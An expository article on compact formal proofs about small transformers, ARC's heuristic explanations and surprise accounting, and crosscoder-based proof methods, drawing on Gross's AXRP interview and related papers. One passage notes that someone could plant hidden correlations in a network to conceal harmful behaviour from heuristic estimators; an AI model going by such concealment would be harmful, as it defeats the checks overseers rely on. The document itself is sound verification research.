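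A proof that allows for an error of 43 can't show that 62 gets more attention than 56. One that allows for 2,732 can't even show that 63 gets more than 0, because the whole range of scores is only about 435. The certified accuracy for this network was 63.5 percent with the two-group limit. Taking the tables one at a time cut it to 29.3 percent, although the network and the explanation were the same. The last number in a sequence also affects the logits directly, by a route that bypasses attention. When the researchers used singular values alone to bound the remainder in that route, the average bound fell to 0.0003 percent, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

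The attention remainder does nothing by the usual standards of interpretability. Gross recalled on AXRP that removing it to leave only the rank-one part of the table seems to make the network slightly more accurate.

The remainder still has some structure. Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders 100 times with random numbers of the same typical size, and the largest row difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. The errors tend to be larger for larger numbers. The researchers suspect that training does less to remove them there, because a large maximum is usually further above the next-largest number. The effect is small, but treating the remainder as random would underestimate the largest row difference by almost a third.

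### Where multiplying out stops working

For this network, the easy solution is to multiply the tables together and read the 1.85 from the result. The work grows with the square of the vocabulary size, but the work of reading the weights once grows only linearly. Multiplying the tables therefore takes more work by a factor of roughly the vocabulary size, which is 64 here and might be 50,000 in a language model. Filan objected on AXRP that this is still far less work than running the network on every input. Gross agreed, but his concern was with nonlinear layers.

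A checker can't merge the tables on either side of a ReLU. If a neuron receives 0.005, an unexplained error of up to 0.01 in either direction means its ReLU could be on or off, so the checker has to split cases or carry ranges of possible values forward, as robustness verifiers do. Gross accepted Filan's summary that an exact treatment then amounts to running the network on every input. Ranges take less computation, but their overestimates multiply from layer to layer. If each of ten layers overstated the error by a factor of 23, as the singular values do for the attention scores, the total error would be overstated by a factor of about 40 trillion.

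A person who understood why the errors cancel could perhaps write that reason into the proof. But Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short reason that people can understand. They cite work by Hänni and colleagues on error correction in networks with random weights, where training has not made the errors cancel. If they are right, studying a network further won't produce a short proof in those cases, because none exists.

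ARC makes a similar argument from mathematics, where it is often hard to prove that something lacks structure. Nearly everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it. The comparison with neural networks is imperfect because π has infinitely many digits, whereas a network is finite and a checker can always settle the matter by brute force. The conjecture about networks is only about the length of the proof, and it is hard to test because failing to find a short proof doesn't show that none exists.

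### Changing the network

One response is to train the network a little further, or fine-tune it, until the noise is small enough to ignore. Gross said on AXRP in March 2025 that he was advising projects that tried this. The bounds are so loose because they multiply norms together, so shrinking every norm would tighten them quickly. If fine-tuning shrank each of the four attention remainders to a tenth of its size, every limit based on a product of four norms would fall by a factor of 10,000. Even the Frobenius limit would drop from 2,732 to 0.27, well below the true error of the original network.

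The resulting theorem is about the new network, which would have to replace the old one in use and may be less accurate. Gross thinks people might accept this where the stakes are extremely high. For large models that nobody has modified in this way, he expects little to be possible beyond merging near-identical inputs.

Fine-tuning can only remove noise that serves no purpose on any input. Other noise comes from parts of the network that are useful on some inputs but only interfere on others. Networks represent many features (directions in their internal activity, each standing for a property of the input) in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the features have to overlap a little. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for a given set means comparing every pair. Gross said that checking substantially faster would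 require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

His alternative is to place the features systematically, so that a short argument limits all the overlaps at once. A standard construction from coding theory allows such an argument. It divides 1,369 coordinates into 37 blocks of 37. Each polynomial of degree at most 2 modulo 37 defines a vector with one nonzero entry per block, equal to $1/\sqrt{37}$, and the polynomial's value at the block's number determines the position of the entry. There are $37^3 = 50{,}653$ such polynomials, and two different ones agree in at most two places, so the overlap between any two vectors is at most 2/37, or 0.054. For the same number of random vectors, the largest overlap would be about 0.17, and finding it would take 1.3 billion comparisons.

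In a network built this way, training can't place features wherever they would be most useful. Overlap between related features is often useful because it lets the network treat them alike, and the construction would prevent it. Gross thinks such networks are needed but gave no method for training them.

### Sampling the noise

A prover can also leave the network unchanged and accept a small chance that the bound is wrong. Filan proposed on AXRP to compute a random sample of the product's entries and infer how large the rest are likely to be. If 300 randomly chosen entries are all small, then with 95 percent confidence at most about 1 percent of the entries are large. In the four-number task, the last number in a sequence attends to three others and to itself. Checking the 64 self-attention entries separately leaves three random entries per sequence, so at most about 3 percent of sequences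 involve a large one. Sampling would save nothing in the four-number network, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000, computing 300 entries would take about 600 million multiplications, compared with 2.6 trillion for all of them.

In Filan's version, only the checker's choice of entries is random, so the 95 percent figure holds for any weights. He distinguished this from assuming that the weights themselves are random, which would be unsafe if someone had chosen them to cause harm. Gross called Filan's idea a great approach and said he was looking for someone to work on it with him. Gross had started with proofs partly because mathematicians have long-established rules for combining them. Whoever designs a sampling method has to decide how to combine separate estimates into a statement about the output and, because several routes through a network can share the same table, whether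 those routes also share samples.

The method also loses the main advantage of proof over testing, and at the same 5 percent risk, plain testing estimates this network's accuracy more precisely. Sampling entries doesn't help with rare failures either, since up to 1 percent of the entries may be large without anyone noticing. It would still be useful for grading explanations, which is Gross's main reason for wanting compact proofs.

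### Presuming independence

Heuristic arguments go further and replace the upper limit on the noise with a best guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the rule behind them. If someone knows the averages of two quantities $X$ and $Y$ but nothing about how they are related, the default estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

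and it stands until someone points out a connection. The calculation with 1,024 errors used this rule when it set every $\mathbb{E}[e_i e_j]$ to zero.

Their main example is estimating how many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) there are up to a million. A random number in this range is prime with probability about $1/\ln 10^6$, or 1 in 13.8. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, both would hold for about one number in 191, which gives 5,239 pairs.

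The events are related, however, and each connection changes the estimate. If $x$ is a prime above 2, it is odd, so $x+2$ is also odd and twice as likely to be prime, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it by a quarter, because the probability that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, not the 4/9 that independence would imply. The corrections for all larger primes bring the overall factor to about 1.32 and the estimate to about 6,900. Allowing for the fact that primes are more common among smaller numbers raises it to about 8,250. The actual count is 8,169, so the heuristic estimate is close even though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

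The same rule also predicts 5,239 pairs of primes that differ by one, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one number in every pair must be even. Christiano and colleagues point out that the rule would assign probability 1 to the false claim that infinitely many such pairs exist. The probability accounts for chance but not for an overlooked connection.

More information can also make an estimate worse. In the twin prime example, the correction for even numbers moves the factor from 1 to 2, which is further from 1.32. Christiano and colleagues don't expect any method to avoid this entirely, so someone could push an estimate in a preferred direction by choosing which arguments to present.

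Mathematicians have long used such reasoning. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions heuristic arguments for Fermat's last theorem and for how often patterns occur in Conway's Game of Life, but finds little earlier work on the rules these arguments should follow. Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that applies such rules. It would read a claim and any number of arguments and always return a number, whereas a proof checker reads a claim and a proposed proof and gives no verdict unless the proof is valid.

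In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, it should respect proofs, and giving it the same argument twice should not change its estimates. An estimator that returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper limits lacks the first property. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 but too complicated to prove anything else about. The estimator then returns 1/2 for each of $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. These estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1. At the time, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

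### ARC's alternative to proof

ARC, where all three of them worked, hopes to apply this kind of reasoning to neural networks. ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks because a proof has to account for every way the parts might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. In ARC's example, one neuron in an image classifier detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. To guarantee how the later neuron behaves, a proof would have to show that no third neuron cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers normally assume that no such neuron exists unless someone finds one. A heuristic explanation makes this assumption explicitly, and confidence in it comes from a thorough search for exceptions.

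ARC tested the idea on the four-number network. A draft by Gabriel Wu follows roughly the same steps as the 95 percent proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are. This shows that much of the looseness in the proofs comes from assuming worst-case errors. The result is weaker evidence that the method is useful, because random testing also gives accurate estimates for this network.

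Since a heuristic explanation has no proof length, ARC measures its quality with a method it calls surprise accounting. The total surprise, in bits, is the number of arbitrary-looking facts in the explanation plus the improbability of the behaviour given those facts. ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
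|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true for 3/4 of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row gives the full reason. One half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other, and the final OR is true if either half is true. Unlike the two explanations before it, this one is also a proof. Compact proofs have separate scores for length and tightness, and it isn't obvious how to trade one against the other. Surprise accounting puts both in the same unit, so a computer could search for the explanation with the lowest total. In 2024, ARC proposed doing this search by gradient descent while the network is being trained.

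Heuristic explanations give up soundness, so their estimates can be too high or too low. The estimates also have no confidence level, because nobody can calculate the chance that an important connection has gone unnoticed. Training makes such connections more likely because it adjusts all the weights together. Someone who wanted to hide harmful behaviour in a network could also create them deliberately. In the four-number network, where nobody had tried to hide anything, the attention errors were still 40 percent larger than expected by chance.

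On the AXRP podcast, Gross suggested, as a compromise, using ordinary proof for the parts of a network that have structure, and sampling or default guesses only for the rest. He said this was not ARC's own view.

### From a general estimator to competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made its goal more specific. According to *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, ARC now aims to predict properties of a network's outputs with methods that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. This is a much more modest goal than an estimator for any mathematical claim, and the methods can be tested directly against what developers already do. In June 2026 ARC still described its work as theoretical research on how to produce formal mechanistic explanations of network behaviour.

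The best chance of beating sampling is on rare events. Suppose a network causes a disaster only when two independent conditions both hold, and each holds on one input in a thousand. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, each condition will hold about ten times, but there will almost certainly be no disaster. Multiplying the two measured rates gives an estimate of about one in a million, which counting disasters in the sample could not provide.

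The estimate depends on the two conditions being unrelated. If they tend to occur together, the true rate could be far higher than the estimate even if the sample contains no disasters. Explaining why each condition arises might reveal the connection. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes a similar use of heuristic explanations in mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a network produces an output for a different reason than usual.

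For language models, whether two conditions occur together depends on what people write as well as on the weights, so analyzing the weights alone cannot determine it.

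## Why proofs written by hand do not reach large models

For every proof described so far, a person chose the cases, designed the program $C$ and worked out the argument $Q$ on paper. The amount of work this takes may have confined these proofs to tiny networks. Another possibility is that an ordinary large model has no proof that is both short and informative, in which case more workers wouldn't help.

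### What one proof takes

Gross and colleagues began by reverse engineering a network that takes four numbers as input. They plotted the tables that determine where it attends and what it copies, and saw that it attends more to larger numbers. They then measured the same tables in all 151 networks to check that the explanation held.

The proof writer next sets a limit on the proof's length and chooses cases that fit within it. Gross told AXRP that if the limit grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, he can treat each combination of the last number, the largest number and the largest of the rest as a separate case. He can also use a candidate answer in place of the largest of the rest, and he can choose differently for different parts of the network. He always has to treat each possible largest number separately, because the network receives numbers as unrelated symbols, with nothing to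 mark 62 as close to 63.

The cubic proof, which certifies about 95 percent, needs little insight. According to Gross, it is enough to know that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token, and everything else can go into the error terms.

Consider the sequences that end in 12 and contain 62 exactly once, as their largest number. The two remaining places hold smaller numbers $t_1$ and $t_2$, so there are $3 \times 62^2 = 11{,}532$ such sequences. Leaving aside small effects of position, the network prefers 62 to a given wrong answer when

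$$A + h(t_1) + h(t_2) > 0$$

Here $h(t)$ is the attention on the number $t$, before the network converts it into a share, multiplied by how much $t$ shifts the result toward 62. $A$ is the same quantity for the 12 and the 62 together. The left-hand side is the average of $A + 2h(t_1)$ and $A + 2h(t_2)$, the values for sequences in which the two smaller numbers are equal. So if the network is right when $t_1$ appears twice and when $t_2$ appears twice, it is also right when each appears once.

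The program needs 62 checks for this group, one for each number that could appear twice. If 60 of them succeed, the proof certifies $3 \times 60^2 = 10{,}800$ sequences. Covering every possible last and largest number takes about 179,000 checks, while a brute-force proof runs 16.8 million sequences.

The network attends slightly more to some positions than to others, which complicates the argument. Gross and colleagues describe their solution as optimizing by hand. They consider small changes to a sequence, such as replacing one number or swapping two, and design the relaxation so that if no small change makes a sequence worse, no other sequence is worse. A person has to find that relaxation and prove that it has this property.

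A tighter limit on the proof's length means starting again. If the proof may grow only with the square of the vocabulary size, the program can't examine three numbers together. The proof therefore groups all sufficiently small numbers and assumes the worst about what the network copies from them. It counts a sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the largest. If a proof required every smaller number to be at least 3 below the largest, this rule alone would limit the bound to 88 percent, and a gap of 6 would limit it to 72 percent. A wider gap makes the remaining sequences easier to certify, so someone has to find a gap that balances the two effects.

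Some of the shortcuts gave vacuous bounds, and the researchers had to find ways to repair them. One repair, which they call the mean+diff trick, applies to a margin of the form $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ when the program can look at only two variables at a time. The simple approach adds the smallest value of $f$ to the smallest value of $g$. Suppose $f$ is 0 when $y=1$ and 10 when $y=2$, while $g$ is 10 when $y=1$ and 0 when $y=2$, plus or minus 1 depending on $z$. The true minimum is 9, but the simple approach gives $0 + (-1) = -1$, because it uses $y=1$ for $f$ and $y=2$ for $g$. The trick moves the average of $g$ over $z$, written $\bar g(y)$, into the first part:

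$$\min_{x,y,z}\,(f+g) \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\big(f(x,y) + \bar g(y)\big) + \min_{y,z}\big(g(y,z) - \bar g(y)\big)$$

In the example, this gives $10 - 1 = 9$. The trick works well here because $g$ depends strongly on $y$ and hardly on $z$, and a person learns this by studying the network. In the four-number networks, the trick raised the average bound of one quadratic proof from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with almost no extra computation.

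Gross and colleagues combined such choices into 100 proof strategies, in addition to the brute-force and cubic ones. All their experiments, including training, took less than 1,000 hours of processor time, so computing power did not limit them. Filan, who managed the research of the group-operation paper's lead author, said on AXRP that much of that project had seemed incredibly tedious to him, with long calculations about matrix products and error terms. This fits Gross's estimate that error terms make up nearly all of a proof.

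### What carries over to the next network

Much of this work has to be done only once for each architecture, because $Q$ holds for any weights. Besides the 151 four-number networks, Gross and colleagues tried their strategies on 604 networks that read more numbers or a larger range of numbers. The table gives rounded averages for the cubic proof on numbers from 0 to 63.

| Numbers in the input | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic proof | Certified accuracy |
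|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 34 million | 95.3% |
| 5 | $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ | 67 million | 94.1% |
| 10 | $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 270 million | 91.4% |
| 20 | $3.6 \times 10^{44}$ | 540 million | 88.4% |

For 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about $10^{21}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes. The bounds get looser as the input grows. Doubling the range of numbers also loosens them, lowering the bound for ten numbers from 91.4 to 88.2 percent. All these networks have a single layer, so the results don't show how tight the bounds would be for a deeper network.

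A different architecture needs a new $Q$, but parts of the old one may be reusable. Gross had suspected that his error calculations for the four-number task were specific to it. He told AXRP that exactly the same calculations then recurred in the work on modular addition and on groups, and he expects them to apply to almost any network that multiplies matrices and compares logits. He agreed with Filan's comparison to experimental science, where each experiment needs its own hypothesis but researchers can reuse the statistical tests. Gross and colleagues also expect the theorem about repeated numbers to cover tasks other than finding a maximum in which a network picks one element from a sequence.

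Each task has had a different explanation. Attending to the largest number has little in common with approximating an integral or with a system of penalties for wrong reorderings. Researchers had to discover each explanation by studying trained networks, and two earlier explanations for the groups turned out to be incomplete. The reusable part of a proof therefore makes up most of its length but contains little of the insight.

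For a language model, the explanation would have to cover far more. Gross complains that most interpretability research explains one interesting behaviour on a tiny fraction of the data, using a tiny fraction of the model. Running such an explanation takes about as much computation as running the network on those few examples, so it hardly shortens a proof about the whole distribution. He would like researchers to try to explain everything the network does on all the data, even if only roughly.

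### Why parameter counts are a poor guide

The four-number network has 8,320 weights: 128 for the positions in the sequence, 2,048 for reading numbers in, 4,096 for attention and 2,048 for producing the answer. DeepSeek-V3 has 600 to 700 billion, more than 70 million times as many. If labour grew in proportion, a proof that took someone a month for the small network would take at least six million years for the large one.

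There is no reason to expect this proportion to hold. Going from four numbers to 20 adds only 512 weights if the network keeps the same width. It multiplies the length of the brute-force proof by more than $10^{30}$, yet the researchers could keep their explanation and strategies. But adding one layer of ReLUs required a new explanation and a new way to bound the nonlinear step, even though those networks are also tiny by current standards.

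The labour of writing a proof by hand depends more on how many different mechanisms a network contains, and how they interact, than on the network's size. A network with a billion weights that only found the largest of many numbers might need little new thought. A language model of the same size would need a great deal, because it handles grammar, arithmetic, facts and much else, and nobody has a complete list of its mechanisms. Size still affects the proof, since a larger network has more small errors to bound, but people can't remove that difficulty just by working longer.

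### Too little labour, or no short proof?

Labour is a large part of the difficulty of verifying ordinary software. Gross told AXRP that verifying a program has traditionally taken 10 to 100 lines of proof for every line of code. Gross and colleagues point out that people have verified very few large software projects, and that any verification project takes a lot of work regardless of its size. But programmers usually have a reason to believe that their code works, and a proof can spell that reason out. A neural network's weights come from training, which keeps whatever reduces the error, so nobody had a reason for each weight, and the network may work without any short explanation of why.

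Gross calls finding reasonably short proofs "understanding-complete," a phrase modeled on terms such as NP-complete. It means, roughly, that a person can't find such a proof without understanding the network. For example, Gross and colleagues couldn't find a low-compute bound for the copying step in the four-number network and had to multiply the tables out. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the network copies 64 different numbers through an internal space of only 32 dimensions. More generally, they argue that the difficulties in writing proofs are difficulties in understanding networks, and they regard it as an open question whether interpretability can provide enough understanding of large models.

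If they are right, the shortage of people to write proofs is a smaller part of the labour problem than the scientific work of understanding the network. This still assumes that the network can be understood, but a network can follow a simple algorithm closely enough to give the right answers while deviating from it in ways that have no simple description.

The group-operation networks are a useful test because a program did the work for each new network. But 45 of the 100 networks trained on $S_5$ deviated from the explanation, so writing the same proof more carefully would not have helped. The experiment doesn't show whether more research could find a second explanation that fits them or whether their deviations are too irregular for any short explanation.

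Ayonrinde and Jaburi also attribute the difficulty to the networks themselves. They name superposition noise, the interference between overlapping features, as the obstacle for much larger models, and don't mention the effort of writing proofs by hand. However, they make this point in a footnote and give no measurements. Gross and colleagues conjecture that such noise often has no short explanation, but they call this speculation.

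Gross gave the clearest forecast in March 2025, when Filan asked him on AXRP whether to expect compact proofs about models such as GPT-4 or DeepSeek R1. Gross replied that the question was how compact a proof could get before its bound became vacuous, and that realistically one shouldn't expect any compact proofs about such models. He didn't think there would be one for a model deployed without changes to make it easier to interpret, unless the proof amounted to running the model on every input and merging a few almost identical cases. Such merging saves little. If one text in ten repeated another apart from details like capital letters, the proof would be about a tenth shorter than brute force.

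He was more hopeful about models that developers reshape to match whatever partial explanation they have. He saw no fundamental obstacle to proofs about such models, though he expected the work to be very difficult. He had just been describing ways to change networks when he said, earlier in the interview, that he hadn't met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, so that remark doesn't contradict his doubts about unmodified models.

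His forecast probably does not rest on a shortage of human labour. In the same conversation he said that AI systems were already nearly good enough to write routine proofs about software, and he was founding a company to automate such work. He therefore expected labour to become cheap, yet still predicted that unaltered models would not get compact proofs. The forecast is one researcher's judgment, based on experience with very small networks.

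Free and unlimited labour would remove several limits. Workers could write a new $Q$ for every architecture, formalize it in a proof assistant and include the rounding errors that the first paper left out. They could try thousands of relaxations instead of a hundred, which would probably improve some of today's bounds. Gross suspects he has missed some tricks for the shortest four-number proofs. Workers could also study a language model's mechanisms one by one for as long as it took.

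Free labour wouldn't make the shortest proof any shorter. If bounding a network's errors takes as much computation as running it on every input, then so does checking any proof of the bound, however many people worked on the proof. It also wouldn't make a trained network match its explanation more closely.

Unlimited labour could settle whether a short proof exists. There are finitely many possible proofs of any given length, so workers could write out every one and check whether any certifies a useful bound. This is infeasible in practice because there are about $10^{301}$ strings of just 1,000 bits, and a proof about a real network would be far longer. Any realistic search covers a minute fraction of the possibilities, so failing to find a short proof is weak evidence that none exists.

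Success would be much more informative. Gross said that a sufficiently compact proof about a large model would establish that the model can be compressed and that the explanation researchers are looking for exists, even if a computer found the proof and nobody could follow it at first. Researchers would then have to translate the proof from mathematics into terms a person can understand, and he was optimistic that they could do so if it was short enough.

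## Building proofs from automatically learned features

The slowest part of writing a compact proof by hand is studying the trained network, and a crosscoder could take over that work. A crosscoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activity at several layers from a few active features. Gross told AXRP that crosscoders excited him because their output comes close to a proof almost automatically. A general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof works for any network that has a crosscoder. In *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Manning-Coe, Read, Soligo and colleagues, including Gross, described such a method and tried parts of it on small language models.

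### How a crosscoder learns features

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders, which read these lists from many layers at once. If $a^l$ is the activity at layer $l$, the crosscoder computes a single list $u$ of feature strengths and uses it to rebuild the activity at every layer. Leaving out a constant in the second formula,

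$$u = \mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum_l E^l a^l + c\Big), \qquad \hat a^l = D^l u$$

The tables $E^l$ are the encoder and the tables $D^l$ are the decoder. There are usually more features than numbers in $a^l$, but nearly all the entries of $u$ are zero for any one token. Lindsey and colleagues achieve this by training the crosscoder to minimize

$$\sum_l \|a^l - \hat a^l\|^2 \;+\; \sum_i u_i \sum_l \|D^l_i\|$$

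The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for each active feature. This penalty grows with the feature's strength and the size of its decoder entries $D^l_i$.

This penalty can distort the features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* uses crosscoders to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, and finds that the penalty can make a concept present in both versions look as if only the fine-tuned one has it. Manning-Coe and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features, an average of 20 per token. Badly chosen features can only loosen a proof's bound, not invalidate it, as with wrong labels in the group proofs.

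### Why one layer at a time is not enough

The older tool is the sparse autoencoder, which does the same for a single layer. Gross said on AXRP that a prover can use a sparse autoencoder to choose the cases for that layer, but not to learn what happens before or after it. A proof has to follow each input from the first layer to the last. Autoencoders trained on different layers produce unrelated lists of features, so the prover would also need a rule for computing each list from the one before. Gross's impression was that research on linking such features mostly identifies which ones are connected, not how to compute one from another.

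There may also be more links than necessary. Fillingham and colleagues (2025) point out that training autoencoders in isolation does nothing to keep connections between layers sparse, so an early feature can needlessly affect many later ones. They built a benchmark, SCALAR, to measure how sparse these connections are.

A crosscoder has one list of features for all layers. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of two features that persist through several layers and combine into a third. Separate autoencoders would describe this with 13 features, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. On an 18-layer model, the crosscoder had a lower loss on evaluation data than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. It needed about twice as much training computation to reach a given loss, but training is part of the search for a proof and doesn't add to the proof's length.

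Gross also thought parameter decomposition suits compact proofs because, like a crosscoder, it is meant to explain the whole network on all the data. It splits the network's weights, rather than its activity, into parts, only a few of which should matter for any one input. Gross thought both methods came fairly close to his target proof length, but he described a proof procedure only for crosscoders.

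### From features to a proof

The proof bounds the network's loss, so $b$ is now an upper limit and a lower $b$ is better. Manning-Coe and colleagues simplify the problem by treating each token separately and leaving out the tables that turn tokens into activity and activity into logits. The loss is then the distance between the final activity $a^N$ and a target $y$.

The prover runs the network on the whole dataset, encodes the activity for each token, and writes the resulting $u$ into the proof. This takes more computation than a brute-force proof, but it is again part of the search for a proof. The checker doesn't run the encoder. It takes $u$ as a list of numbers from an unknown source and tests how well the decoder's output fits.

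The checker first computes the loss the network would have if the crosscoder were perfect, by decoding $u$ to the last layer, skipping the layers in between, and comparing $D^N u$ with $y$. It then decodes $u$ to the first layer and measures the distance $\varepsilon^0$ between the result and the real input.

It then has to carry this distance through the network. Let $f^l$ be the computation in layer $l$, and let $K^l$ be a Lipschitz constant for it, the most by which the layer can stretch a distance. The error after layer $l$ is at most

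$$\varepsilon^l = K^l\,\varepsilon^{l-1} + \|f^l(D^{l-1}u) - D^l u\|$$

and the loss is at most $\varepsilon^N + \|D^N u - y\|$. The last term in the formula for $\varepsilon^l$ is the difference between what the layer does to the rebuilt activity and what the crosscoder gives as the next layer's activity. If each layer could triple distances and added a new error of 0.1, a starting error of 0.1 would grow to 12.1 after four layers.

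Computing that last term separately for every token would mean running every layer on every token, which is what the proof is meant to avoid. This is where the features serve as cases. For each feature $v$, the prover defines a function $g_v^l(u_v)$ that describes what the feature contributes to the next layer by itself. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\|f^l(D^{l-1}u) - D^l u\| \;\le\; \Big\|f^l(D^{l-1}u) - \sum_v g_v^l(u_v)\Big\| + \sum_v \|g_v^l(u_v) - u_v D^l_v\|$$

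Each term in the second sum depends on the strength of a single feature, so the checker can tabulate it once and look it up for every token. The first part is zero if the layer's response to a combination of features is the sum of its responses to each feature separately. Otherwise it measures how much the features affect one another, and a crosscoder by itself provides no information about that.

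### Interactions at a neuron

Suppose three features are active and contribute 3, 0.5 and −0.2 to the input of one neuron. Its output is $\mathrm{relu}(3.3) = 3.3$. Manning-Coe and colleagues choose $g$ to keep only the largest contribution at each neuron, which comes from what they call the dominant feature. Here this gives an output of 3, so the error is 0.3. The checker can bound the error without computing it exactly, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. Discarding the other two contributions therefore changes the output by at most $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$.

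For a neuron that receives 1, 0.9 and −0.8, the actual error is only 0.1, but the limit on the error is 1.7, which is more than the neuron's output of 1.1. The method works well only if one feature dominates.

If $p_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to the input of neuron $k$, and feature $i$ is dominant there, the interaction measure is

$$I^l_k(i,j) = \frac{\|(W_{\text{out}}^l)_k\|}{N^l}\,|p_j|, \qquad p_j = u_j\,(W_{\text{in}}^l D^{l-1}_j)_k$$

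$W_{\text{in}}^l$ and $W_{\text{out}}^l$ are the tables of weights leading into and out of the neurons. The factor $\|(W_{\text{out}}^l)_k\|$ measures how strongly the neuron affects the next layer, and $N^l$ makes layers with different amounts of activity comparable.

The right-hand side doesn't include the dominant feature's strength. The measure shows how much error comes from ignoring feature $j$, which isn't always an interaction in the ordinary sense. For example, if two features contribute 3 and 0.5 to a ReLU's input, the output is 3.5, the sum of what each would produce alone, but the measure still counts the 0.5 as an interaction.

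Keeping the two largest contributions corrects this. The remaining interaction between them is

$$\mathrm{relu}(p_1+p_2) - \mathrm{relu}(p_1) - \mathrm{relu}(p_2)$$

which is zero whenever both have the same sign. In the harder example, keeping both 1 and 0.9 lowers the limit from 1.7 to 0.8. Manning-Coe and colleagues extend this to any number of features with Shapley–Taylor indices, a standard way to divide an outcome among interacting causes. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features, while their simpler measure grows only linearly. When they deleted features at the neurons according to each method in turn, the effects on the network were similar.

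Filan asked on AXRP why checking pairs should be enough, when three or five features might interact unexpectedly. Gross replied that the prover can choose the size of the groups, and that larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. Checking features one at a time would give the shortest proof, but the proof couldn't use the fact that one feature is stronger than the others. With 100 active features, it would have to treat each one as if it were the strongest and count the other 99 as errors of full size. Pairs are the smallest groups that allow a comparison. Gross's plan was to start with pairs, measure where the bound is bad, and use triples or larger groups only there.

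### Interactions in attention

Attention combines features from different tokens. In "The capital of France is," the network has to bring information from "France" to the last word, so the attention score depends on what each of the two positions contains. Manning-Coe and colleagues first subtract the average activity at each position and train the crosscoder on the remainder. The score then splits into four parts, depending on whether the average or the features supply each side. The part in which features supply both sides is

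$$\sum_k \sum_m u_k^{(i)}\, u_m^{(j)}\; (W_Q D_k)\cdot(W_K D_m)$$

where $u^{(i)}$ and $u^{(j)}$ are the feature strengths at the position that attends and the one that receives attention, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the attention tables. The product at the end doesn't depend on the text, so the checker can compute it once for every pair of features. In an example text, one pair had a much larger product than any other. If this is typical, a short list of pairs might describe an attention layer well.

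This covers only the raw attention scores. A proof would also have to bound the step that turns scores into shares, and the information that attention then moves. Manning-Coe and colleagues have not yet worked out these parts or the normalization steps that rescale activity between layers. They suggest that one could train networks without normalization.

### What the proof would cost

Gross estimates that the checker first makes one pass over the data to decode the features and compute the logits, which takes little compute. It then uses compute equal to the number of features squared times that of one run of the network. On AXRP, Filan and Gross tried to work out whether this is less compute than a brute-force proof needs, but did not settle the question. Gross said it would be "at least slightly embarrassing" if the crosscoder saved nothing over brute force, and acknowledged that it might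 not.

The main model in the 2026 paper is TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which writes simple stories on request. It has four blocks, each with an attention layer and a layer of neurons, and represents each token with 768 numbers. The crosscoder has 1,536 features. The dataset contains 2.1 million stories, or 420 million tokens if a story averages 200 tokens. A standard block of this width takes about 7 million multiplications per token. Computing logits for the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens takes another 39 million, more than the four blocks together.

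| Work for the checker | Multiplications | Share of brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: the whole network on every token | $2.8 \times 10^{16}$ | 100% |
| Crosscoder proof: logits for every token | $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ | 58% |
| Crosscoder proof: every pair of features | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 0.6% |

The proof saves a little over 40 percent of the computation here. The pairs take little computation, because 2.4 million runs of the network replace 420 million. But the pass over the data still takes a lot, because most of this model's computation goes into the logits. With the same computation as the proof, a prover could run the network on 58 percent of the stories, choosing those with the most correct predictions, and certify at least 58 percent of its true accuracy. A crosscoder proof of accuracy would therefore need a tightness above 0.58 to be worth having.

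The logits take a smaller share of the work in a larger model, about 2 percent for one with 10 billion weights, a width of 4,096 and the same vocabulary. The comparison with brute force then depends on the number of features. Checking all pairs of features takes as much work as brute force once the number of features reaches the square root of the number of tokens, which is about 20,000 for the stories and about 450,000 for a dataset of 200 billion tokens. With a million features, checking the pairs would take five times as much work as brute force on the larger dataset.

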